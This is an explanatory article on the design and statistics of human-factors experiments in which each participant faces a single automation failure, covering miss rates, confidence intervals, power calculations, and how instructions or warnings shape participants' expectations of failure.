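# Measuring the First-Failure Effect: Statistical and Design Problems of Experiments with One Automation Failure per Person

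## What is a first-failure experiment, and why does each person supply only one observation?

In a first-failure experiment, people supervise an automated system that works correctly for some time and then fails once, usually without warning. The researchers record whether each person notices the failure and how they deal with it. The automation can be an autopilot, a driver-assistance system, a tool that advises air traffic controllers, or an aid that diagnoses faults in a technical plant. The experiments normally take place in simulators because real failures would endanger pilots and drivers.

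First-failure experiments belong to human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. They matter in practice because of very reliable automation. A person supervising a system that fails once in several years has little reason to watch it and little practice in taking over. The psychologist Christopher Wickens (2021), in a talk for NASA titled *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, argued that people often respond poorly when automation fails, and that they respond worst to the first failure because they do not expect it at all. They may not notice that something is wrong, they may misunderstand what the system is doing, or they may have lost the manual skill that the automation replaced.

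*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on two concepts often used to explain such lapses. Complacency is checking automation too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for the supervisor's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated aid even when it is wrong, by following bad advice or failing to act when the aid gives no alert. The review found both problems in experts as well as novices.

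### A typical session

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports an experiment with all the usual steps. In it, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. From time to time a part such as a valve or sensor broke, and the participant had to find the cause and order the right repair. These faults were a routine part of the task. An automated aid named the cause of each fault and, once the participant confirmed its diagnosis, carried out the repair. An automation failure was a wrong diagnosis by this aid.

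The participants first practised for about four hours without the aid, learning to identify and manage seven kinds of fault by hand. On a second day they took a 45-minute test, and only those who passed continued. This screening matters because people who cannot diagnose a fault on their own would accept a wrong diagnosis out of ignorance, and the researchers could not use that acceptance as evidence about reliance on the aid.

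On the third day the experimenters introduced the aid and let the participants try it briefly, during which all its diagnoses were correct. They warned participants that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should cross-check every diagnosis before confirming it. They told everyone that the session would last five 30-minute blocks, but no group worked for more than four, so nobody could guess when the end was near and become more watchful.

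The aid then diagnosed either five or twenty faults correctly, depending on the group, before it gave the critical wrong diagnosis. The program stopped as soon as the participant accepted or rejected that diagnosis, so three days of work produced only one such outcome per participant. The experimenters then asked which readings the participant had looked at and what those readings had shown. Of the 11 people who followed the wrong advice, six had not checked all the necessary information, while five had checked everything they needed and followed the advice anyway. Recording only whether participants accepted or rejected the diagnosis would not have distinguished the six from the five.

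Other researchers keep the order of events but change the details. In a robotic-arm experiment that Wickens described, participants practised for several hours with perfect automation and completed six correct trials. On the seventh, the automation used wrong coordinates and guided the arm towards a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed. In *How Can I Trust You?* (2025), 40 drivers with little or no experience of automated driving completed a familiarisation drive and two drives of about 15 minutes each, then a third with a failure at its beginning or end. These drivers received no information about the system's limits, whereas Reichenbach and colleagues told their participants outright that the aid could err. Both procedures produce a first failure, but it may not have surprised the two groups equally.

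Finally, the procedure needs a rule for when a missing response counts as a miss. Sometimes the task sets the deadline, such as the moment the arm hits the table or the car hits another vehicle. When the failure is wrong advice, no time limit is needed, because accepting the advice is the error. In other cases the researchers have to choose a time limit, and their choice affects the result. Suppose that, of 20 people who face a failure, eight respond within five seconds, six take between five and ten seconds, and six never respond. The miss rate is 60% with a five-second limit and 30% with a ten-second limit.

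Such limits can be hard to justify. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, built a computer model of pilots' visual attention that counted an event as missed if the simulated eye did not reach it within 7.5 seconds. They chose this figure because it best fit the available data, and conceded that they had no firmer basis for it.

### The effect is a difference between two conditions

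The first-failure effect is worse detection or handling of a failure because it is the first, other things being equal. In terms of miss rates, it is a subtraction:

first-failure effect = P(miss | first failure) − P(miss | later failure)

Here P(miss | first failure) is the probability that a person misses a failure when it is the first one they have encountered in the study. The second term is the probability that they miss the same failure, in the same circumstances, when they have already encountered one. A positive result means that a person is more likely to miss the failure when it is their first.

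A high miss rate on the first failure is not enough to show a first-failure effect. People may miss a failure because its signs are faint, the time limit is short, another task occupies them or their training was poor, and all of these would also hamper someone who had seen the automation fail before. Suppose 12 of 20 participants overlook a small change on a display. If 12 of 20 comparable people who have already seen a failure also overlook it, the first-failure effect is zero, despite the 60% miss rate. If only four of the 20 experienced people overlook it, the effect is 60% minus 20%, or 40 percentage points.

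Hooey, Wickens and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, pooled results from flight simulators and found close to no first-failure effect for unexpected events inside the cockpit. Pilots missed 41% of these events, whether first or later.

In the experiment with the life-support system, by contrast, the miss rate was much lower and there was a clear difference. Reichenbach and colleagues randomly assigned participants to groups. For half of them, the critical wrong diagnosis was the first error they had seen the aid make. The other half worked to essentially the same schedule, except that the aid had also given a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Nine of the 44 people who had not seen an earlier error followed the critical wrong diagnosis (20.4%), compared with two of the 44 who had (4.5%). Although about four out of five people handled their first failure correctly,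 the gap of about 16 percentage points is evidence for a first-failure effect. Without the comparison, the experimenters would have had an error rate but no way of knowing how much of it came from inexperience with failure.

### Why the observation cannot be repeated

Once participants notice a failure, they know that failures happen. An experimenter cannot undo that knowledge, and a further run of correct automation does not seem to erase it, at least within a session. Participants who saw a wrong diagnosis at the start lost much of their trust in the aid. In the group that then saw twenty correct diagnoses, trust recovered slowly but never reached the level of the group without an early failure. Over the whole session, people with the early failure also checked more of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, 97.4% compared with 92.0% for people without it.

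Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, reported a similar pattern from earlier experiments with this kind of task. Participants were more inclined to rely on the aid without proper checks if they had never experienced it failing, for example in training. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, recommended exposing people to a failure during training so that a failure in later use "won't be the first failure". In an experiment, a participant who has already experienced a failure can't provide another first-failure observation.

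Testing people again after they miss the failure rarely helps, even though they may still believe that the automation is perfect. In many tasks, the consequences soon reveal the failure. For example, a wrong repair in the life-support simulation leaves the alarm red, and in a driving simulator the car crashes. If the failure stays hidden, only the people who missed it remain naive, and they are probably the ones who check least. A second measurement would then come from an unusually inattentive part of the sample.

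It is also unsafe to infer how a person would respond to a first failure from their responses to several later ones. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues borrowed Nassim Taleb's term "black swan" for a truly surprising event, such as a failure on the last landing of an otherwise smooth series. They called an event a "gray swan" if it was merely unexpected, such as the failure of one system after a different system had failed earlier. Their model treated the two as points on a single scale of expectancy and underestimated the gap between them. One explanation they offered is that the first failure differs in kind from everything that happens after the pilot realises that failures can occur. Another is that the studies of first events more often used a display that draws the pilot's eyes down into the cockpit. If the first explanation is right, we can learn little from a participant's responses to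 later failures about how that person would have handled the first.

In a typical experiment on reaction time or visual search, each person completes hundreds of trials, so a sneeze or a lucky glance on one trial has little effect on the average. Researchers can also balance the order of the conditions, with half the participants doing the easy version first and half doing the hard version first, so that practice and fatigue affect both versions equally. They can't do this in a first-failure experiment, because order is what they are studying and no one can experience a second failure before a first. Each person also supplies only one observation. Someone who would miss such failures half the time is recorded as either a miss or a detection, and the experimenter has to recruit more people to get more observations.

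Researchers can present many failures to each person if they are asking a different question. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) examined how drivers exercise control when automation fails silently. Every automated drive in the simulator contained a silent failure that put the car on course for a side collision with a motorcycle. The experimenters told the drivers beforehand that the system was still in development and might falsely detect objects, potentially leading to collisions. This design suits the study's purpose, but only the first of those drives could contain a first failure, and even then the drivers had reason to expect problems.

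Aviation psychologists have known for a quarter of a century that standard methods are poorly suited to rare events. In *Attention to safety and the psychology of surprise*, Wickens (2001) pointed out that most research on attention and human response analyses "typical" or "average" behaviour, while aviation accidents are rare and often begin with surprising, atypical events. A surprising event becomes typical if it is repeated often enough to produce a good average. Hooey and colleagues, citing Wickens's paper eight years later, wrote that simulations of unexpected events are often limited to "one data point per subject", which they said restricts both the conclusions researchers can draw and how far the findings apply to other events and scenarios.

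The effect is hard to measure for four reasons. First, there are few data. In the longer sessions that Reichenbach and colleagues ran, three of 22 participants followed the wrong diagnosis when it was the aid's first error and two of 22 when it was the second, a difference of one person. Second, by the time people have grown used to correct automation, they are also more practised and perhaps more tired. Third, researchers must choose a comparison, such as a later failure, the performance of people who have already seen the automation fail, or work without automation. These comparisons can give different answers. Fourth, with a single failure per person, researchers must choose what goes wrong, such as a missing alert, wrong advice or a silent loss of control. A poor response may therefore reflect the kind of failure more than the fact that it came first.

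## How much can one observation per person show?

When Hooey and colleagues pooled their flight-simulator studies by phase of flight, they found that pilots missed 50% of unexpected events during departure, 47% in cruise, 39% on approach and 20% while taxiing. But the departure figure came from a single study of eight pilots, and Hooey and colleagues told readers to be cautious about it. If each pilot met one event, only four pilots missed it, and the true rate could be far from 50%.

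Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with the observed count. The usual choice for small samples is the exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval, which Thulin (2013) defines in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* using two tail probabilities. For four misses among eight pilots, the lower end of the 95% interval is the true miss rate at which four or more misses would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which four or fewer would. This interval runs from about 16% to 84%. It includes the taxiing rate of 20%, so the results from these eight pilots don't establish that the miss rate is higher during departure than during taxiing.

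"Exact" means that intervals built this way contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated studies, whatever that rate is. This guarantee makes exact intervals wider than good approximate ones. Thulin showed that the average difference is about 1/n, where n is the number of people, or 12.5 percentage points for eight pilots. The Wilson interval, an approximate method that many statisticians recommend, runs from 22% to 78% here, so switching methods still leaves a wide interval. Adding people narrows the interval slowly. Sixteen misses among 32 people give an exact interval of about 32% to 68%, so four times as many people roughly halve the width. By Thulin's sample-size formula, an interval 20 points wide requires about 106 people when the true rate is near 50%.

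A study in which nobody misses the failure can look more conclusive than it is. Suppose ten people meet a failure and all ten notice it. The formula in most introductory textbooks then gives an interval of zero width, as if the researchers had proved that nobody ever misses it. A better approach is to ask how high the true miss rate could be without making ten detections in a row implausible. If each person has probability p of missing the failure, all ten notice it with probability (1 − p)^10. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

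upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten people the bound is 26%, so a ten-person experiment can record no misses even if a quarter of all supervisors would miss the failure.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, presented the same bound for small safety trials and warned against concluding that a treatment is harmless just because a small group of patients had no adverse events. The formula also gives the sample size a researcher needs. To conclude that the true miss rate is below 5%, 59 people must experience the failure and all must notice it. For samples above 30, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* suggests the simpler approximation 3/n, and also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the events. In a first-failure experiment, that includes asking whether a generous time limit let slow responses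 count as detections.

### How many people does a comparison need?

A difference between two miss rates is less certain than either rate alone. Suppose one group faces its first failure and a separate group faces a second or later failure, with true miss rates of 48% and 29%. These are the pooled rates that Hooey and colleagues obtained for first and subsequent unexpected events.

Researchers usually plan for 80% statistical power, so that four out of five such studies would detect the difference at the 5% significance level. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for two independent proportions:

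n per group = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true miss rates. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. The square brackets contain the variability of the yes-or-no outcomes, and the denominator is the square of the difference the study is looking for. With 48% and 29%:

n per group = 7.85 × [0.2496 + 0.2059] / 0.0361 ≈ 99

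That is about 200 people, each of whom may need hours of training to produce one yes or no. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a variant that uses the average of the two miss rates to calculate the variability expected under no difference. It yields 102 per group. Both formulas assume that the two miss rates come from different people. If the same people meet both failures, the data are paired and need a different calculation.

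Few simulator experiments have nearly that many participants. The table uses the first formula in reverse to calculate power from sample size. Its last column gives the approximate 95% interval for the difference if a study observes exactly the true gap of 19 points.

| People per group | Power | Interval for the difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12% | −28 to 66 |
| 12 | 16% | −19 to 57 |
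| 25 | 29% | −7 to 45 |
| 50 | 51% | 0 to 38 |
| 99 | 80% | 6 to 32 |

With 12 people per group, five out of six such experiments would fail to detect a real effect. Even in the study with 99 per group, a failure coming first could raise the miss rate by anywhere from six to 32 percentage points. Naqvi and colleagues point out that this is a general problem with power calculations, since a study large enough to detect an effect is usually too small to estimate its size precisely.

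These figures may also be optimistic, because they assume the true difference is 19 points. Naqvi and colleagues recommend treating published effects as upper bounds, since significant results are more likely to be published. Hickey and colleagues note that halving the effect quadruples the required sample. If the true rates were 38.5% and 29%, a difference of 9.5 points, the formula would give about 385 people per group.

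### Eight to ten pilots

Simulator time is expensive and professional pilots are hard to recruit, so even a well-designed aviation study may involve only eight to ten of them. In *Predicting Pilot Error in NextGen*, Christopher Wickens, Angelia Sebok, Brian Gore and Becky Hooey, who had run and pooled such studies, judged that a sample this small is often adequate for evaluating routine performance but lacks the statistical power to establish how pilots respond to off-nominal events. These are events outside normal operations, including automation failures, and the researchers called them "the critical break points of aviation safety".

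Ten pilots can be enough to compare two displays in routine flying but far too few to compare them at a first failure, because routine flying supplies many measurements per pilot. Suppose a pilot's height on approach varies randomly by 10 metres from one landing to the next. The average of 20 landings varies by only 10/√20, or about 2.2 metres. Each pilot can also fly with both displays, which removes stable differences between pilots from the comparison. If the displays differ by about one standard deviation of the pilots' individual difference scores, ten pilots give roughly 80% power. Each pilot has only one first failure, so there is nothing to average, and a yes-or-no result carries less information than a measurement in metres or seconds.

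Differences in error rate between conditions become less reliable when error rates are low, as Wickens and colleagues pointed out. Suppose a training programme halves the miss rate. A study needs about 59 people per group for 80% power if the rate falls from 48% to 24%, but about 432 if it falls from 10% to 5%. The sample-size formula depends on the absolute difference, which is 24 points in the first case and 5 in the second. A researcher therefore needs more participants to study a well-designed system, whose failures most people notice, than to study a bad one.

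The shortage of errors also limits the usefulness of computer models, which some researchers use in place of missing pilots, because testing a model of responses to failure requires the same scarce observations that the model is supposed to replace. In the same review, only nine of 17 modelling exercises on pilot error came with data that could test the model even partially, and none of those tests compared predicted and observed error rates quantitatively across conditions.

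### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

Because of low power, most small studies find no effect, and those that do find one overstate its size. The amount of overstatement can be calculated from the small counts.

Fisher's exact test is a common choice with 12 people per group. It holds the total number of misses fixed and gives the probability that chance alone would divide them between the groups at least as unevenly as in the data. Suppose five of the 12 people who meet a first failure miss it, and none of the 12 who meet a later failure do. There are 42,504 ways to choose which five of the 24 people miss. All five are in the first group in 792 of these, and all five are in the second group in another 792. The two-sided p-value is therefore 1,584 divided by 42,504, or .037, which is below the usual threshold of .05.

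The groups here must differ by at least five people to reach significance, and a difference of five is enough only when nobody in one group misses or everybody in the other does. Six misses against one is also a difference of five, but the p-value is .069. In the middle of the range, the groups must differ by six people, for example nine misses against three.

With 12 people per group, the groups must differ by at least five people, or 42 percentage points, for the result to be significant under Fisher's test. If the true miss rates are 48% and 29%, a difference of 19 points, any significant result will show a difference more than twice the true one. A typical study would find six misses in one group and three in the other, which gives a p-value of .40. Only about one study in twelve would reach significance in the expected direction, and the average difference in those studies would be 54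 points, nearly three times the true one.

One in twelve is about 8%, half the 16% in the table. The table uses a normal approximation, which treats the count of misses as continuous, although it can only be a whole number. With small groups, this limits the p-values a test can produce. *Do Baseline P-Values Follow a Uniform Distribution in Randomised Trials?* simulated 10,000 comparisons of two groups of ten on a yes-or-no outcome and found only a few distinct p-values. A p-value of exactly .05 is seldom possible, so the effective cutoff for Fisher's test is usually the next smaller possible value. As *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* explains, the test therefore rejects a true hypothesis of no difference less often than its stated level. With 12 people per group and a miss rate of 38.5% in both, it does so about 2% of the time instead of 5%. The stricter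 cutoff reduces false positives but also lowers power.

Low power also makes a significant result less likely to be real. If 100 experiments looked for an effect that exists and another 100 for one that doesn't, then with 16% power and a 5% false-positive rate, 16 of the first group and five of the second would be significant, so about a quarter of the significant findings would be false. With 80% power, five of the 85 significant findings would be false. Low power is a practical concern in health professions education. Naqvi and colleagues report that, in a review of studies from that field, the median sample was 25 and only about one study in five could reliably detect even a large effect.

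The life-support experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues was much larger than most, with 44 people per group. Nine people in the first-error group followed the wrong advice, compared with two in the comparison group. Fisher's test gives a p-value of .049 for this difference; with eight instead of nine, the p-value would have been .089. The approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 29 percentage points. The experiment supports a first-failure effect, and random assignment makes it unusually informative. But the observed difference of 16 points is about the smallest that could have been significant with two errors in the comparison group, and the true effect in that task could easily be smaller.

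### Moderators need far more people

Most researchers want to know whether the effect exists and also whether it is larger after a long run of correct automation, when the failure is silent, or when the operator is inexperienced. Factors that change the size of the effect are called moderators. Testing a moderator means testing an interaction, which is a difference between two differences.

The cost follows from simple variance arithmetic. Let N people take part, and let σ² be the variance of one person's outcome. Splitting them into two groups of N/2 gives a difference with variance

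σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N

To test a moderator, the researcher splits the same N people into four groups of N/4 and subtracts one between-group difference from the other. The result combines four group averages, each with variance σ²/(N/4), so its variance is 16σ²/N and its standard error is twice that of the simple difference. An interaction as large as the simple difference therefore needs about four times the total sample, and an interaction half as large needs about sixteen times.

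Suppose a loud alarm removed the first-failure effect completely. Without the alarm, people would miss 48% of first failures and 29% of later ones, and with it they would miss 29% of both. The interaction would be 19 points, as large as the first-failure effect itself. Detecting even an interaction this large with 80% power takes about 190 people in each of four groups, or about 750 in all, compared with about 200 in all for the first-failure effect alone.

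With small samples, an effect can also be significant in one condition and not in another even if the conditions do not really differ. In the shorter sessions that Reichenbach and colleagues ran, six of 22 people followed the wrong diagnosis when it was the aid's first error and none of 22 when it was the second, a significant difference by Fisher's test (p = .02). In the longer sessions the counts were three and two, which is far from significant. These two results do not establish that the first-failure effect occurs only in short sessions. That conclusion requires a test of the difference between the two gaps, which were 27 percentage points in the shorter sessions and 5 in the longer ones. The gaps differ by 23 points, with a rough 95% interval from −4 to 49, which includes zero.

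Pooling published studies does not remove the difficulty. In their black-swan analysis of the simulator studies, Wickens and colleagues wanted to classify events by phase of flight, expectancy, location and the presence of two kinds of display. This produced 64 combinations, but the 25 available studies left several empty and others with too few observations for a reliable estimate. They had to merge categories, and they raised the significance level from the usual 5% to 10%. For the simple comparison of 48% with 29%, that change reduces the number of people needed per group from 99 to 78, but it doubles the nominal risk of a false positive.

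### What the group's miss rate hides

Testing each person once cannot show whether people differ in their chance of missing a failure, however large the sample. In one large population of drivers, every driver might have a 50% chance of missing a particular failure, while in another, half the drivers would always miss it and half never would. A researcher who tests 20 randomly chosen drivers once each can expect about ten misses from either population, with the same variation from sample to sample. Testing 10,000 drivers once each would estimate the 50% miss rate very precisely but still could not distinguish the two populations.

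The reason is that the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome depends only on the average miss rate. If m is the average and pᵢ is the miss probability of person i, then

m(1 − m) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The first term on the right comes from chance within each person, and the second from stable differences between people. The first term accounts for the whole 0.25 among the coin-tossing drivers, and the second does among the drivers who are either always right or always wrong. An experiment with one observation per person can estimate only the sum of the two terms.

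Two observations per driver would distinguish the populations. In the first population, assuming that the two outcomes are independent and the miss rate stays the same, half the drivers would miss one failure and notice the other, while no driver in the second would. But only one of the two observations could be of a driver's first failure.

How to reduce the risk depends on whether particular people reliably miss failures or everyone is equally likely to miss one. Selecting or training people differently might help in the first case, but in the second, selection achieves nothing and the display or the alarm needs to change. A miss rate of 50% describes the group and need not describe any individual in it. *The mean as a multilevel issue* argues more generally that psychologists who use averages carelessly can create an illusion of stability in behavioural data.

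Researchers often try to get at individual differences by correlating each person's outcome with a questionnaire on trust or personality. The single yes or no limits how strong such a correlation can be. If a trait affects the outcome only through a person's miss probability, then

expected correlation = r × s / √[m(1 − m)]

where r is the correlation between the trait and people's true miss probabilities, and s is the standard deviation of those probabilities. Suppose the average miss rate is 50% and most people's own probabilities lie between 30% and 70%, so that s is about 0.2. Even a trait that tracked these probabilities perfectly would then correlate only 0.4 with the observed outcomes. A trait with a respectable true correlation of 0.5 would show up as 0.2. A study needs about 194 people to detect a correlation of 0.2 with 80% power, whereas 29 would be enough for a correlation of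 0.5 if the researcher could somehow observe the miss probabilities directly.

With 20 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant. The ceiling in this example is 0.4, so any significant correlation would be an overestimate, even for a perfect trait. In the coin-tossing population, s is zero, so no trait measured beforehand can predict who will miss the failure.

Wickens noted that the correlation between trust, which is an attitude, and dependence, which is a behaviour, is often positive but low. He explained that people may do a task themselves because they enjoy it, even though they trust the automation, or use automation they distrust because they are overloaded or their employer requires it. These are good reasons not to treat a trust questionnaire as a measure of dependence. In a first-failure experiment, however, a weak correlation would also appear if trust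 strongly affected dependence but one observation per person measured dependence too imprecisely to show it, so a researcher cannot tell from a correlation near zero which explanation is right.

### Reading a non-significant result

Suppose an experiment finds six misses among 12 people facing a first failure and four among 12 facing a later one. The observed difference is 17 percentage points, close to the assumed true effect of 19, but its approximate 95% interval runs from −22 to 56. The data are compatible with a large first-failure effect, with none, and with people handling first failures better than later ones. Fisher's test gives a p-value of .68, which therefore doesn't show that being first made no difference.

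The non-significant result is weak evidence against an effect, because it was likely whether or not there was one. With 12 people per group, Fisher's test gives a non-significant result about 91% of the time if the true rates are 48% and 29%, and about 98% of the time if both are 38.5%. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely, and learned only that the result was not significant, should lower the probability of an effect from 50% to about 48%.

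Some researchers respond to a non-significant result by calculating the study's power from the difference they observed. Naqvi and colleagues reject this practice because the calculation adds nothing to the p-value. To support a claim of no meaningful effect, researchers need an interval that excludes every difference that would matter. If they regard ten points as the smallest important difference, the interval must stay inside ±10 points. At miss rates like those in the example, it takes about 175 people per group to get an interval that extends ten points on either side of the estimate. That interval would stay inside ±10 points only if the estimate fell almost exactly on zero, so reliably ruling out a ten-point difference requires more people.

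Small experiments can still be useful. Hickey and colleagues report that some methodologists accept underpowered trials if the researchers are fully transparent and work hard to minimise bias, because a later analysis can combine the trials. Hooey and colleagues pooled their simulator studies because many lacked the power to support conclusions on their own. The argument for pooling depends on the non-significant experiments being available too. If journals published only the significant ones, an analyst who combined many experiments with 12 people per group would estimate a difference of about 54 points when the true difference was 19, and adding more of these experiments would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

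## Did participants really not expect the failure?

Recruiting more people makes a miss rate more precise, but the rate is still hard to interpret if some of them were waiting for the failure. Researchers tend to call a first failure unexpected because it came first, but whether that follows depends on which of three things they mean by "first". The failure may be the first in the part of the session that the researchers score. It may be the first the participant has ever experienced with this automation, including in practice. Or it may be the event that first makes the participant think a failure is possible.

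In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) gave 24 engineering students a version of the life-support task, with an aid that raised the alarm and diagnosed each fault. The experimenters warned all of them that the aid could fail. For half the students, the aid missed two of ten faults in training, and the experimenter's feedback told them about the misses. The other half trained with an aid that made no errors. In the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth.

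All the students met a first failure at the tenth fault if "first" means first in the scored test. If it means the first they had experienced, only those who had trained with a perfect aid did. If the failure had to be what first made them consider that the aid could fail, none did, because the warning had already made them consider it.

Experiencing failures in training made a large difference. Among students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to respond before a reading passed the outer limit of its target range, compared with 18.2% of those with that experience. These percentages match eight of 10 people and two of 11, so the 62-point difference has a rough 95% interval of 28 to 95 points. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the students' rates of late or missing responses were 22.2% and 18.2%.

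A warning evidently did not replace experience in this task. It may still have helped, but every student received it, so the study could not test this. The failures in training showed students that failures happen, but also gave them practice at spotting faults that raised no alarm.

Writers on the subject sometimes treat people who have never experienced a failure as people who do not expect one. Slides published by the National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, use the term "black swan" for very rare events that users of automation do not consider will happen, "at least to them", and give the example of an automation failure for someone who has never experienced one. The students who had only heard the warning had not experienced a failure, but they may have considered that one could happen to them. An intermediate state is probably also common, in which a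 driver, for example, knows that driver-assistance systems fail but does not expect a failure on the way to work.

### How participants come to expect a failure

Practice is the most direct way participants come to expect a failure. Many driving experiments let people rehearse taking back control before the test, so that fumbling with the controls doesn't affect the results. But a rehearsal changes skill as well as expectation. According to *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, people who repeatedly face a few types of failure may become highly practised at responding to those types. People can also come to expect only the types of failure they have met. At the end of Bahner and colleagues' test, the aid named the wrong cause for a fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. The share was almost the same in the groups trained with and without missed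 alarms, so experiencing missed alarms had not put students on guard against wrong advice.

General instructions seem to have less influence. In the first of two experiments, Manzey and colleagues warned 42 students that the aid could err. After the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, 18 of the 42 students accepted a wrong one. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that instructions cannot prevent automation bias but might reduce it.

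Telling people about an aid's errors can even make them trust it more. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, participants who knew the false-alarm rate of an automated target-recognition aid trusted it more than participants who did not. Telling participants that an aid is imperfect therefore may not make them more suspicious.

Consent forms have to describe the study before it begins, and the description can reveal that the automation will fail. Participants who read the title "Responses to automation failure" learn to expect a failure. The title "Working with automated systems" is also accurate but reveals less. A notice that the simulated drive may include a collision reveals more than the second title and less than the first, and the experimenter may be required to include it.

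Past participants can also tell future ones about key details of a study, which psychologists call crosstalk. *The Prevalence and Prevention of Crosstalk* (2014) reports it at all five universities studied, although a laboratory procedure designed to discourage it worked. In a first-failure experiment, one remark such as "the autopilot cuts out near the end" is enough to spoil an observation. People who have done the same task in other studies can also produce different results, even if they do not remember doing it, according to research by the psychologist Jesse Chandler and colleagues described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*.

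The setting also gives participants reason to expect a failure, because experiments that pay people to watch a working system in a simulator usually include one. Pilots have further reason, since airlines use simulators to train them for emergencies. Overstating the length of the session, as in the life-support experiment, hides the timing of a failure, but participants can still expect one.

Participants who expect the failure can shrink the measured effect. If a share q of the people facing a first failure already expect one, and behave like people who have experienced one, then

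measured effect = (1 − q) × true effect

The earlier power calculation used miss rates of 48% and 29%. If 30% of participants expect the failure and therefore miss it at the lower rate, the measured effect falls from 19 percentage points to 13, and the number of people needed per group for 80% power doubles from 99 to about 200. This is a pessimistic case, because results from Bahner and colleagues suggest that knowing about failures changes behaviour less than experiencing them does.

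### Changing the expectation but not the experience

*Detecting a Single Automation Failure* (Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) directly varied participants' expectation of a failure in simulated air traffic control. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of this kind of task. Participants watch a map showing about eight aircraft, accept aircraft that enter their sector and hand off those that leave. They also look for conflicts, pairs of aircraft on course to come within five nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The more highly automated aid resolves a conflict by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. When it fails, it does nothing, but the screen still shows it as active. Participants who miss the conflict get an alert only after the two aircraft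 have come too close.

In the experiment by Bowden and colleagues, some participants worked without automation and others had automation that detected and resolved every conflict except one. Instructions led participants to expect either constant or variable reliability, and the automation missed the conflict when they expected reliability to be either high or low. Nobody had seen the automation fail before then, so differences in experience of failure could not prompt the groups' different expectations.

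Participants detected the failure better when it came at a time when they expected low reliability. They trusted the automation more when they expected high reliability, but their trust also rose with time on task before the failure, so the instructions did not keep their attitudes constant for the whole session. Participants with automation reported a lower workload but felt more disengaged and did no better on the tasks that remained manual.

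These results are a good reason not to assume that a participant's first failure is unexpected. If two people face their first failure after the same flawless run, the one whom the experimenter has led to expect trouble is more likely to notice it. Miss rates from two first-failure experiments are therefore hard to compare if the instructions differed.

Bowden and colleagues compared first failures only with each other. No participant faced a second failure, so the experiment cannot show how much of the first-failure disadvantage would remain if people fully expected the first failure. Participants who were told that the automation was currently less reliable may also have concluded that the experimenter wanted them to watch it more closely.

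*The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* reports much less influence on behaviour. Participants were told that the automation was right 90%, 75% or 60% of the time, when it was actually right 75% of the time. Their initial expectations matched what they were told. After the first day, those told 90% judged the reliability about correctly, but those told 60% kept underestimating it throughout experiments lasting two and four days. Even so, the groups differed little in how they used the automation.

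The failure rate may explain why the instructions mattered more in the air traffic task. When automation errs a quarter of the time, people soon see for themselves how reliable it is, whereas people who have yet to see a failure have only the instructions and a run of successes to go on. A long run of successes also gives participants good reason to doubt an experimenter who told them the automation was 60% reliable. If it really were, five correct trials in a row would happen about 8% of the time, but twenty in a row only about once in 27,000 attempts.

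### Warn people, say nothing or mislead them?

The best argument for a warning is that real operators know their equipment can fail. Pilots and plant operators learn this in training, so an experiment on people who believed automation was perfect would represent few of them. A warning is also honest, and it gives all participants the same information. If they still miss the failure, as 18 of 42 did in Manzey and colleagues' experiment, nobody can say the experiment tricked them. But a warning makes the failure somewhat less surprising, because participants who heard it an hour ago are probably more alert than working operators who heard one years ago.

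Saying nothing about reliability avoids both warning participants and lying to them. It suits research on consumer products, since many drivers use an assistance system without reading the manual, and it comes closest to reproducing a failure that the user never considered. But participants then make their own assumptions about reliability, which the researcher neither controls nor knows.

Misstating reliability is harder to defend, but it can isolate the effect of expectation. Automation that behaves identically for everyone cannot be both highly reliable and unreliable, so researchers who want to assign expectations at random will usually have to tell some participants something untrue. Telling participants that the system never fails may also give them an expectation that no operator outside the laboratory has. Participants who discover the deception have less reason to believe the next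 experimenter.

For research on trained operators, a truthful general warning seems the better default, as long as the researchers publish its exact wording. Deceiving participants about something else, such as the length of the session, harms realism less than deceiving them about reliability.

### Why answers after the failure are unreliable

In a debriefing after the session, researchers can ask participants whether they expected the failure. It makes sense to ask first what they thought the study was about, and only then whether they suspected a failure and whether anyone had told them about it. But by then participants know what happened, and hindsight makes events seem more predictable than they were. Participants who caught the failure may sincerely remember being suspicious, while those who missed it have a motive to say that nobody could have seen it coming.

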